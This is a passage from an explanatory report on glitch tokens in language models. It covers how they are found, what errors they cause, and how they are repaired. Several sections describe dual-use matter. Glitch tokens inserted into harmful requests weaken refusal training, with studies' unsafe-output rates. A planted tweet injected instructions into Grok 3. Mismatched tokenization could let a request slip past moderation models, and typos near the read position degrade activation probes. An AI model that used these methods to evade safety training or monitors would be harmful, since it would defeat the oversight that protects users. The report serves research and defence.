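If the company publishes its tokenizer, researchers can test every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an older GPT-3 model called text-davinci-003, repeating each experiment five times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same vocabulary and shared 1,827 glitch tokens, which Li and colleagues report as a 65% overlap. In their tests on open models, checking each entry once used about 40 tokens of text per entry, so a vocabulary of 200,000 entries would take only around 8 million.

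Borrowing candidates from an open model with a related vocabulary takes less work. The Qwen models inherited much of their vocabulary from GPT-4, so tokens whose vectors look untrained in Qwen are good candidates for GPT-4. Land and Bartolo tried such tokens on OpenAI's models and found that every model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Some then couldn't distinguish the original string from their own wrong copy, and others began to repeat themselves.

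The tokenizer alone can also provide candidates. Land and Bartolo searched the tokenizer Anthropic had published for Claude 2 for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since such tokens are likely to be leftovers from merging. Their candidates included "CandidateFaciNum", which is part of "iCandidateFaciNum", and "BFrontend", which is part of "DVBFrontend". Claude 2.1 had trouble with some of these candidates.

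For these tests, Land and Bartolo prompt the model to reformat Python code that contains a list of passwords. The model must put each password on its own line and copy it exactly, however strange it looks, or the program will break. The passwords contain the suspicious tokens, sometimes after a short label so that the string doesn't begin with a space. Land and Bartolo found that this prompt produced fewer false alarms than others, presumably because passwords don't call for correction or explanation.

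Failures to repeat a string can also give clues about a model whose tokenizer is secret. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with a leaked early version that appeared to derive from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on strings typically under-trained in the company's smaller open models. It also sometimes answered with control tokens that later appeared in another Mistral model's tokenizer.

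Without access to the weights, though, a failure is harder to interpret. Most of these tests show only the model's output, so researchers can't apply a 1% threshold or tell whether the model has trouble reading the token or writing it. A company can also change the system at any time, as OpenAI seems to have done with ChatGPT in February 2023. A correct copy proves little if the string is no longer a single token. None of the Claude 2 candidates caused failures in the Claude 3 models, most likely because Anthropic had changed the tokenizer, so those tests don't show which tokens in the new vocabulary are under-trained.

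## What security failures have these tokens caused?

Glitch tokens cause errors in ordinary tasks and have weakened models' safety behaviour in experiments, but no publicly documented attack seems to have relied on an under-trained token. When five models were asked to answer a question about a name, copy a sentence or complete code containing a glitch token, about 71% of the tokens led to at least one error. When harmful requests contained glitch tokens, models gave unsafe outputs 23% of the time in one study and 96% in another. The tokens' contribution to these rates is unclear without knowing how often the same models give unsafe outputs when no glitch token is present.

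### Accidental errors

Web developers could run into one glitch token by accident. In an example from *GlitchPatch*, by Tang and colleagues, a model given "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but given "fortawesome" it describes a game about building forts. The joined form is a single glitch token, while the spaced form consists of normal tokens. Developers need the joined form because the icon library, Font Awesome, publishes its packages under names that begin with "@fortawesome". The string is therefore common in web code, so the model may have seen the token often in training and misread it for some reason other than under-training.

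Tang and colleagues also measured how often such errors occur. They drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random from each of five models' lists and tried each token in three tasks:

- **Entity questions.** The model answered a question about something whose name contained the token. Another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged whether the answer was relevant, and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.
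- **Verbatim copying.** The model repeated a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens. The copy had to be exact, apart from spacing.
- **Code completion.** The model finished a function that used the string as a name, and had to use that name correctly.

| Task | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity questions | 43.7% | 36.4%, 46.5% |
| Verbatim copying | 39.5% | 33.3%, 45.2% |
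| Code completion | 52.6% | 45.6%, 56.3% |

On average, the models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The other 29% or so passed all three. If failures on the tasks were unrelated, only about 9% would have, so the same tokens tend to cause failures in several tasks.

Tang and colleagues don't report how the models did on these tasks with normal tokens, and models make some mistakes with any unusual name. But when the same strings were encoded as different tokens, average accuracy over the three tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, which means the models made about two-fifths fewer errors.

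The 70.7% is a share of randomly drawn tokens rather than of requests, so a string that almost nobody types counts as much as a common one. In four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. The share was highest for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at 7.6%. Tang and colleagues had a replacement split for the tokens in 489 of these cases, counting each model's attempt at a question separately. Using it changed the result in seven cases, with five answers becoming right and two becoming wrong. None of the seven was a programming problem. Benchmark questions seldom require a model to reproduce an odd string exactly, so these results are weak evidence about tasks that do.

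The damage also seems to stay close to the token. In another test, three models answered questions about the other words in sentences that contained a glitch token. They got 87% to 92% right, and splitting the token differently changed each model's score by only 0.2 percentage points.

The largest of the five models, Llama-3.1-70B, did best on every task but still failed at least one task for 67.4% of its tokens.

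### When an agent passes the string to a tool

A wrong string matters more when the model is working as an agent, carrying out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. A person in a chat may notice that a product name has changed, but a tool usually takes the string it gets literally.

Suppose an agent has to archive a customer's folder, and the folder's name contains a glitch token that the agent miscopies. There are several possible results:

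- No folder has the wrong name, so the tool returns an error. The agent can try again, but may well write the same wrong name.
- The tool creates a new folder with the wrong name, and the files end up where nobody will look for them.
- The wrong name belongs to another customer. The tool archives that customer's folder and reports success.

Similarly, an agent that searches for the wrong string may find nothing, conclude that the record doesn't exist, and base its later steps on that conclusion. The harm depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do and whether anything checks its work.

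Tang and colleagues warn that one wrong string can spread through a workflow in this way, but they tested only single answers. The nearest evidence from real use is the forum reports of OpenAI models printing gambling phrases inside or in place of tool calls. The phrases broke the calls but caused no reported security breach.

### Unsafe outputs in experiments

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report that glitch tokens can easily get around this training. Before repair, the models they evaluated gave unsafe outputs an average of 96.36% of the time. *GlitchPatch*, which shares two lead authors with that paper and says it follows the same approach, found an average of 23.4%. It describes this as reproducing the earlier findings, although the rate is about a quarter as high.

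*GlitchPatch* tested three models on 1,000 harmful requests each. Every request contained a glitch token drawn at random from that model's list. The models ran at temperature 0 and could write at most 64 tokens. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the outputs and agreed with two human annotators on 93 of 100 randomly chosen outputs. The share of unsafe outputs was 30.9% for Mistral-7B, 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% for Llama-3.1-70B.

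The abstract that gives the 96.36% figure doesn't report how the researchers chose the tokens and requests, who judged the outputs, or the rate without glitch tokens. Any explanation of the gap is therefore partly guesswork, but some fit the numbers better than others.

Chance and judging errors are too small to explain the difference. With 1,000 requests per model, random variation is one or two percentage points. Even if every disagreement between GPT-5.6-Terra and the annotators went the same way, correcting for them would raise the *GlitchPatch* average to only about 30%.

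The broad definition of a glitch token also does not fully explain the difference. The *GlitchPatch* lists include tokens that fail only the spelling or length task, and these may have no effect on safety. Tokens that fail repetition make up 49% of the list for Mistral-7B, 57% for Qwen3.8-27B and 63% for Llama-3.1-70B. Even if every unsafe output came from these tokens, their unsafe rates would be about 63%, 39% and 27%. The average would be 43%, less than half of 96.36%.

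The 64-token limit, roughly 50 English words, may explain more. At that length, a model that opens with a warning and then complies might look safe. An output can also count as unsafe without containing anything an attacker could use, because the judge often receives only the start of an answer.

Choosing effective tokens, or trying several per request, could explain the whole gap. If each of a dozen tokens had an independent 23.4% chance of producing an unsafe output, at least one would succeed for about 96% of requests. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model refuses some requests much more firmly than others, and it isn't known whether the earlier study tried several tokens per request. But the two studies' results for the same repair method, GlitchEdit, suggest that they used different kinds of tokens. GlitchEdit removed 97% of the unsafe outputs in the first study and 62%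 in the second, where it could repair only some of the randomly drawn tokens.

If this is right, the rate from the random draw describes typical glitch tokens. The rate from selected tokens would give a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker would look for the most effective ones.

### What was the rate without a glitch token?

*GlitchPatch* doesn't report how often the same models give unsafe outputs to the same requests with nothing inserted, and neither rate can be interpreted without that baseline. If a model gives unsafe outputs to 23% of requests with a glitch token, the token adds 3 percentage points when the baseline is 20%, but 21 points when it is 2%.

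A second control would insert a normal token instead of a glitch token. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one space to the end of the conversation template, the fixed formatting around a request, reliably made open models produce harmful outputs. Many of the tokens that had this effect were very common in training data, and the study attributes the effect to the contexts in which they appear there. If common tokens can do this, a rise in harmful outputs after inserting a glitch token doesn't prove that the token's poor training is responsible.

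*GlitchPatch* kept the text of each request the same and changed only how the tokenizer split the glitch tokens, which lowered the average unsafe rate from 23.4% to 6.1%. Because the strange strings were still there, this is decent evidence that the tokens themselves matter. It suggests that around 17 of the 23 percentage points depended on the tokens, though it doesn't show whether those tokens were under-trained. Attacks that split ordinary text into unusual sequences of tokens exploit a different weakness, since every token involved can be well trained.

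*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports that the unsafe effects carry over to other model families, tokenizers, commercial models and moderation systems. Some of this transfer is unsurprising because many models inherit vocabulary entries from one another. But a tokenizer with an unrelated vocabulary would usually split the same string into several smaller tokens. If the effect persists in a model that uses such a tokenizer, it probably comes from the unusual text or some other part of the request rather than from one badly trained vector.

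### Incomplete byte tokens

Some tokens fail in combination even though each seems well trained. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines tokens that begin or end partway through a character. Suppose one character has the bytes a₁a₂a₃ and another has b₁b₂b₃. A vocabulary may contain the tokens a₁a₂ and a₃b₁b₂b₃. Together they spell both characters, but neither token alone identifies the first character. In UTF-8, the last byte of a three-byte character has 64 possible values, so a₁a₂ can begin up to 64 different characters.

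During training, a model sees an incomplete token only next to tokens that can complete its character. Jang and colleagues suspected that the model comes to rely on those neighbours and fails when the token appears next to unfamiliar ones. Four of the five vocabularies they examined had between 1,222 and 1,320 incomplete tokens, and the much larger vocabulary of Command R had 2,956. They looked for pairs of incomplete tokens that a tokenizer does produce but a model had probably never seen, such as pairs that join characters from different writing systems.

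To rule out under-training, they ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's scores and used only the better-trained half. For each pair of incomplete tokens, they built a matching pair of complete tokens with similar scores. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it with any of their four prompts. They tested 71 pairs on Mistral Nemo and 100 on each of the other models.

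| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete pairs | Incomplete pairs, same text split between characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The first two columns of failure rates don't establish that incomplete tokens cause the failures, because Jang and colleagues matched the complete pairs for training but not for writing system. Some of the incomplete pairs might fail simply because they mix writing systems, such as Hebrew and Korean. To test this, they kept the text the same and moved the boundaries between tokens, with the results shown in the last column. Failures nearly disappeared in Llama and Mistral Nemo and fell by about two-thirds in Qwen, so the incomplete tokens were the main cause in these models.

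The results for the other two models are less clear. EXAONE still failed on half the pairs, so it seems to have trouble with the text itself. Command R did slightly worse after the change. Most of its pairs joined Hebrew with Korean, but that combination doesn't explain the result, because splitting between characters reduced Llama's failures on such pairs from 32 of 38 to 20. Jang and colleagues don't identify the cause.

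Jang and colleagues suggest several ways in which strings that a model can't repeat could cause harm, though they did not observe any of them in practice. A model could corrupt a variable name or database value, and a user could choose a name that an automated moderator can't reproduce. Because the strings differ between models, someone could also use them to identify the model behind an anonymous service, which would undermine blind comparisons in which people vote for the better of two unnamed models.

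Incomplete tokens have caused software faults when models output them. If a model outputs the start of a character and then a token that can't complete it, the result isn't valid text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) shows that byte-based tokenizers make this unavoidable in principle, and links it to bugs in serving engines, the programs that run a model and deliver its output to users. These faults are accidental and can happen no matter how well the model has learned the tokens.

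StarCoder2's tokenizer has a related fault on the input side. Land and Bartolo found that it turns one byte missing from its vocabulary into the end-of-document marker, so a valid character containing that byte can make the model read a control token the user never wrote. The model might then treat the text before and after the marker as unrelated documents. This is a plausible security problem, but no one is known to have exploited it.

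### Clues about private training data

Rare vocabulary entries can also reveal what data a developer used, even if they never make the model misbehave. A username or an odd piece of code is much more informative than a common word, which becomes a token whatever data is used. Land and Bartolo could therefore trace some of StarCoder2's tokens to single documents.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests whether an outsider can use a tokenizer's rare tokens to tell if a particular dataset helped build it. The researchers tokenized each candidate dataset and measured how much of it consisted of rare tokens. They compared the results with those from "shadow" tokenizers, which they trained by the same procedure. As their model of the process predicted, most of the signal came from rare tokens that the dataset used. Deleting those tokens from the vocabulary weakened the signal, but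 the way the tokenizer then split the affected strings could still reveal that the dataset had been used.

This privacy failure occurred in an experiment, and no one is known to have used the method against a company. The method also reveals only the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training text.

### Attacks in use

There seems to be no public record of a real-world attack that relied on under-trained tokens. Tang and colleagues reported their findings to nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that they considered the weakness serious enough to report, but not that anyone had exploited it. The gambling phrases that made some users ask whether ChatGPT had been hacked look like model errors, and nobody has presented evidence of an attacker.

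One live case from February 2025 sounds like an exception because it was described using the term "glitch tokens". *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) discusses a post by Fabian Stelzer, who said that people could insert such tokens into xAI's chatbot Grok 3 by tweeting about them. Stelzer had published a tweet containing an invented keyword and some instructions. When a user's prompt included the keyword, Grok replied with a haiku praising an AI product.

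This was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. Grok apparently searched for relevant tweets before every reply, and the keyword led it to Stelzer's tweet because nobody else had used that keyword. The keyword didn't need to be a single token, let alone an under-trained one.

The case also suggests why attackers may not have bothered with under-trained tokens. Stelzer's trick needed no knowledge of Grok's vocabulary, and it let the tweet's author decide what Grok would say. An under-trained token works only on models whose vocabulary includes it, and its effect is hard to predict.

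The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. If someone used a glitch token to make an agent mishandle a record, the logs would show an odd string followed by a wrong one, which looks like an accidental error. Investigators would have to test whether the odd string was a single token in that model and whether the error disappeared when they split the string into different tokens. Few would think to run these tests unless they already suspected the tokenizer.

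## Do these tokens hinder or help people who audit a model?

Glitch tokens both help and hinder auditors, though the evidence that they help is more direct. Researchers have used them to trace fine-tuned models back to their base models and to learn about training data that developers keep secret, though both kinds of inference can be wrong. But glitch tokens can also affect moderation systems, and under-trained tokens crowd the lists that researchers use to interpret features. Nobody seems to have tested whether glitch tokens cause errors in probes or SAE-based monitors, which analyze a model's internal activity.

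### Monitors that read text

Many developers use a second model to check what users send and what the main model writes. Tang and colleagues report safety risks from glitch tokens that extend to moderation systems and across tokenizers. A moderation system might misread the text, or it might read the text correctly and pass it as harmless because only the main model reacts badly to it.

A monitor with its own vocabulary tokenizes text differently from the model it monitors. A string that is one under-trained token in the monitor's vocabulary may be four ordinary tokens in the model's, or vice versa.

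| Main model | Monitor | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reads the string correctly | misreads it | the monitor misses a harmful request that the model understands |
| misreads the string | reads it correctly | the monitor approves a harmless request and can't foresee the model's odd response |
| misreads the string | misreads it | both fail on the same string, perhaps in different ways |

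*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on how much the vocabulary matters. The researchers asked ten OpenAI models to repeat and explain Chinese entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary that mostly come from gambling and adult websites. Nine of the models use that vocabulary. The tenth, GPT-4-turbo, uses an older one that contains none of these entries, so it receives the same phrases as smaller pieces.

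| Task | GPT-4-turbo | Average of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| repeat ordinary Chinese tokens | 100% | 93.8% |
| repeat spam tokens | 100% | 44.8% |
| explain ordinary Chinese tokens | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| explain spam tokens | 72.2% | 37.4% |

The nine models do about as well as GPT-4-turbo on ordinary Chinese, so weak Chinese can't explain the gap. GPT-4-turbo also has more trouble explaining the spam phrases than ordinary ones, which suggests that some of them are simply obscure.

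A Chinese-language moderation system needs to recognise this kind of phrase, so one built on any of the nine models might miss some of these phrases. However, the study didn't test moderation, and a model may still flag a phrase that it can't repeat.

Glitch tokens hindered one audit. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for similar entries in other developers' vocabularies, they ruled out GPT models as labellers because they couldn't understand the phrases. Instead, they fine-tuned a Chinese model, GLM-4-32B, and gave it Google results for each token. They also had DeepSeek-V3 grade the explanations, partly because its vocabulary lacks GPT-4o's spam entries. This is a sensible precaution, although any replacement judge will have under-trained entries of its own.

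### Monitors that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state h and computes a score such as w · h + b, with w and b learned during training. If the score is high enough, the probe raises an alarm.

The closest evidence on how glitch tokens might affect probes comes from a study of ordinary typing errors. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe to recognise malicious messages from the hidden state at the end of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious messages. When they added about three small errors near the end of each message, it caught 85.4%.

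They also measured how one mistyped letter changes the hidden states of three models. At the affected token, the typo rotated the hidden state by 43° to 56° on average and barely changed its length. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remained in Llama, and the other two models showed a similar decline. If a hidden state is 10 units long, a rotation of 50° moves its tip by 2 × 10 × sin 25°, or about 8.5 units, while a rotation of 7.5° (15% of 50°) moves it by about 1.3. The probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector w, so a typo can change the score much more when it is close to the position the probe reads.

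For this measurement, David and colleagues used typos that didn't change the number of tokens in the word, so the hidden states reflect the model's response to unexpected tokens and not to a longer or shorter split. A glitch token just before the probe's position could plausibly do similar damage, while one much earlier in the message might do little. But typos usually produce well-trained tokens, and an under-trained token could disturb the model in other ways.

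Probes that combine many positions respond differently. One that averaged the last 16 hidden states lost 0.9 percentage points when errors were near the end of the message and 4.5 points when every second word had a typo. Another that used the whole message lost 0.3 points with errors near the end and 16.8 points with typos throughout. By analogy, a single glitch token might hardly affect such probes, but an attacker could scatter many through a message, which might affect them more.

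GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, detects glitch tokens from unusual attention patterns and MLP values inside the model. A monitor could treat the same signs as a warning that the model may have misread its input.

The reasons for concern about SAE-based monitors are only indirect. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that common tokens tend to get their own feature, while less common ones share features. An SAE trained on normal text is unlikely to learn a feature for a token that almost never appears, so it may represent that token's hidden state with features that stand for something else. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features ranked as most related to reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30% to 78% of them got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. A monitor that relies on such a feature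 might miss a word it normally detects when that word is encoded as a different token.

Tools that describe a hidden state in words could fail less visibly than tools that list tokens. If the hidden state represents a token that the model can't write, the tool may substitute another word, as ChatGPT did when it returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp". A researcher who finds "RandomRedditor" in a token list can tell that something is odd, but "distribute" looks like a normal answer. This prediction is based on how the tools work, not on measurements.

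Rare tokens may also distract auditors who use automatic search to find prompts that cause bad behaviour. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) finds that prompts from such searches use more rare tokens than natural text, and suggests that under-trained tokens may give the search a stronger signal. The auditor may then find under-trained tokens instead of problems that ordinary users would encounter.

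### Identifying a model's ancestor

Fine-tuning text rarely contains under-trained tokens, so a fine-tuned model may keep its base model's odd responses to them. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*, Janus and jdp (2023) used these responses to match OpenAI's instruction-tuned models to their base models. They asked each tuned model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted a token it strongly favoured in reply. Then they checked how much probability each of five base models gave that token after the same prompt.

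| Tuned model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Second highest | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada, 0.296% | davinci, 0.204% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage, 0.461% | code-davinci-002, 0.186% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.0072% | 390 |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.037% | 860 |
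| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.057% | 580 |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.0065% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |

The matches for text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are very clear. The post counts the first two rows as matches and the last two as failures, although the ratios are about the same. The model names make the first two matches believable, but an auditor with an unnamed model wouldn't have a name to rely on. The post treats the answer as already known only for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. One commenter asked for false-positive and false-negative rates on models of known origin, but the experiment was too small to provide them.

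Land and Bartolo tested Mistral's "medium" model only on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2. Its failures suggest that it used Llama 2's vocabulary, but they are weaker evidence of ancestry, because models that merely share a tokenizer can fail on the same strings, as GPT-J and Phi-2 do on " SolidGoldMagikarp". The evidence that it also started from Llama 2's weights comes mainly from the leaked version. Models can also be related without failing on exactly the same strings. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed 12 more under-trained tokens in Llama 2 70B than in the 7B version.

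Jdp hoped to use such fingerprints to identify dangerous training runs, so that developers could stop them while the model was still weak. The proposal assumes that training runs settle early into one of a limited number of ways of generalising, and that some of these would lead a model to behave well in training and pursue other goals later. Responses to strange inputs would have to reveal which way a model had settled into. One commenter pointed out that the experiment may only have detected meaningless differences in the models' random starting values. Developers would also need an example of a model known to be deceptive but too weak to be dangerous, which might be hard to find.

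Newer identification methods work without glitch tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares 165 models available through the reseller OpenRouter by how often they give each possible one-token answer. At the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, both occur 7.3% of the time. The method is useful for checking whether a service runs the model it advertises, but less useful for searching through all 165 models, since a 7.3% false-match rate would produce about 12 wrong matches for each model checked. Even so, the study found a service sold as a company's own flagship model whose answers were indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model.

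### Ownership fingerprints

A developer who releases a model's weights may later want to prove that someone else's service runs on a copy. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a secret response into the model before release. They join 11 to 15 randomly chosen under-trained tokens into a trigger and fine-tune the model to answer it with five others. The developer can then send the trigger to a suspect service and check whether it returns those five tokens. Because normal text rarely contains these tokens, the training should do the model little harm, and later fine-tuning should rarely overwrite the response.

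The method worked in all four models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, and training took 6 to 26 minutes. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the response persisted after further fine-tuning on four datasets. When the trigger and response consisted of random vocabulary entries instead, two of the four models never learned the response, so the choice of tokens seems to matter.

However, many of the chosen tokens may not be severely under-trained. Cai and colleagues drew from the 2% of the vocabulary that looked least trained and didn't check the tokens by prompting the model. When Land and Bartolo ran a prompting test on a similar 2% for Llama 2 7B, only 20 of 639 tokens failed. If the two selections are alike, a Llama 2 trigger contains fewer than one severely under-trained token on average.

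The fingerprint can also give false positives. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 5.6% of random sequences produced the secret answer, compared with 2.8% in Vicuna and none in the other two models. At that rate, someone who had copied the Llama model would need about 18 random tries on average to find a sequence that works, and might then train the response away. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method makes such a search easier.

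A dishonest claimant could also send strange tokens to a competitor's model, record the reply and present it as a fingerprint. Glitch tokens make this easy because many models already have stable odd replies to them. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which proposes a different fingerprint, addresses this by having the owner register the secret key with a trusted timestamping service before release.

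### What a vocabulary discloses about training data

The spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary became public almost as soon as OpenAI released the model in May 2024. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese Tokens Reportedly Compromised by Spam and Pornography* reports that Tianle Cai, a Princeton doctoral student, found that most of the longest Chinese tokens were inappropriate or irrelevant phrases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later counted 773 such entries among tokens with more than two Chinese characters, including 459 about gambling and 219 from adult content. They found 48 in Qwen's vocabulary and none in GPT-4's.

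A vocabulary is direct evidence only about the text used to build the tokenizer. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how much it can reveal about that text. BPE always merges the most frequent pair, so each merge limits what the mixture of sources could have been. Suppose the pair "th" occurs 10 times per thousand characters in English and twice in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 12 times in code and never in English. If BPE merged the semicolon pair first and code made up a share c of the text, then

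12c ≥ 10(1 − c) + 2c

so c is at least one half. By combining many such inequalities, Hayase and colleagues estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's and Claude's was code. On test mixtures of five languages, their typical error was only about 0.02 percentage points.

Such precision doesn't help if the tokenizer came from another company. Meta copied Llama 3's first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so they reflect OpenAI's choices. Hayase and colleagues therefore used only the merges that Meta added.

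Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to estimate how much spam GPT-4o was trained on. BPE adds common strings early, so they used a token's place in the vocabulary to estimate its frequency. They estimated from the entry for one adult-film actress's name that related pages made up about 0.5% of the training data, but they describe this both as a share of all the data and as a share of the Chinese data, which are very different amounts. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer, the name was entry 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

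They also say that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". This method should give the two entries nearly equal frequencies, because they are so close together in the vocabulary. The 2.6 figure probably reflects length, since the formula counts bytes and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

More importantly, OpenAI may have removed the spam after building the tokenizer and before training the model. That would explain why the models fail to repeat the phrases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the phrases appeared in the first stage of training but not in later ones. They point out that models given one spam phrase often respond with another, as if they had seen the two together. But under-trained tokens have similar vectors, which could also lead models to confuse them.

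According to OpenAI's model card, GPT-oss uses a tokenizer that extends GPT-4o's, and its training data focused on science, coding and general knowledge. The spam entries came with the older vocabulary, so auditors can't infer from their presence what GPT-oss was trained on.

The recognition test in Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* gives better evidence about the model's own training. A token's number doesn't reveal its characters, so a model that can consistently translate a single-token phrase must have learned about that token in training. A correct translation is much harder to guess than the language, since "Chinese" is an easy guess for an unknown token in this vocabulary.

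The test can't show where the model saw the phrase. Finke found that the OpenAI models tended to do better on phrases with more search results on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Some of those results are spam, but others are lists of phrases for moderators to block, so GPT-5 could have learned an adult website's phrase from GitHub without training on the site itself. One reader objected that the length of a token's vector depends on many factors. That objection weakens conclusions drawn from vector length, but Finke used length only to choose which phrases to test, and the models' answers don't depend on it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a right one, because a model may see a token several times and still not learn what it means.

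## How can glitch tokens be repaired or prevented?

Developers can repair most glitch tokens without retraining the model. In a comparison of four repairs on ten models, the best one fixed 85% of glitch tokens by replacing each in the input with smaller, better-learned tokens that spell the same string. The team that developed this method also ran the comparison. The other three repairs change the model's activations, embeddings or weights. With one partial exception, the repairs leave the unembedding matrix unchanged, so glitch tokens can still appear in the token lists used in interpretability. Prevention would keep them out, and the most effective preventive step is probably to build the vocabulary from the same text used to train the model.

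### Repairs inside the model

Repairing glitch tokens by training the model further on them can make it much worse at other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of repeating a string, its score on the programming problems in HumanEval fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports a much smaller fall on MMLU for the same model, from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the damage depends a lot on the details of the training.

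GlitchProber, a method by Zhang and colleagues, corrects activations while the model runs. It first records how neurons in the MLPs of certain later layers respond to a sample of normal tokens, then picks out those that are active for more than 99% of the tokens and those that are inactive for all of them. When the model reads a glitch token, GlitchProber adds β to the value of each normally active neuron and divides the value of each normally inactive one by α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, for example, a normally active neuron with a value of 0.2 goes to 1.7, and a normally inactive one with a value of 2 goes to 0.5.

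These fixed values repaired 37% of glitch tokens on average over five models. Calculating β and α from the differences between normal and glitch tokens raised the average to 50%. Both methods apply the same correction to every glitch token, so they can't supply the spelling of a particular token. They can only help the model use information it already has about the token, which may be why they fail so often.

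Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. It rewrites a glitch token's embedding without any training. The version they tested for *GlitchPatch* blends the embedding with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens. It tries different proportions in steps of 10%, and keeps the original embedding if no blend makes the model behave better. This should work best for tokens the model has partly learned, because if a token's embedding has hardly changed from its random starting value, its neighbours may be unrelated words.

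GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained branch to two weight matrices in each of the later layers' MLPs:

W′ = W + λAB

Here W is the original matrix, and A and B are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. This technique is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). In Llama-2-7b, W has about 45 million values, while A and B together have about 60,000. Training adjusts only A and B, using the glitch tokens and the correct answers. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model. When λ is 1, the branch affects how the model handles the whole prompt, not just the glitch token.

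### Why deleting a merge breaks normal words

All three methods need access to the model's internals. A developer could instead change the tokenizer so that it never produces the glitch token. The simplest way is to delete the merge that creates the token, which leaves the string split into the two pieces the merge would have joined.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token can break other tokens, because BPE may need that merge to build them. In the nine-word example, deleting the merge that creates "cu" would also stop the tokenizer from building "cup" and "cut", and the model would receive both words as single letters. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that creates "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "infrastructure".

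They deleted the final merge of every glitch token in two models:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% | 40.73% |
| normal tokens broken | 9.73% | 6.48% |
| glitch rate before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| glitch rate after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

The glitch rate rose because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens. In Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones. Deleting further merges, so that the strings split into still smaller pieces, broke even more normal tokens and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. As the pieces got smaller, the share of glitch tokens fixed went from 36.82% to 33.14% to 37.84% in Llama, and from 40.73% to 44.23% to 38.61% in Qwen.

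### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch avoids this damage by leaving the tokenizer alone. The tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" as usual, and if "rastructure" remains as a separate token afterward, GlitchPatch replaces its number with the numbers of smaller tokens that spell the same text. Only glitch tokens have an entry in the replacement table, so a prompt without any of them reaches the model unchanged.

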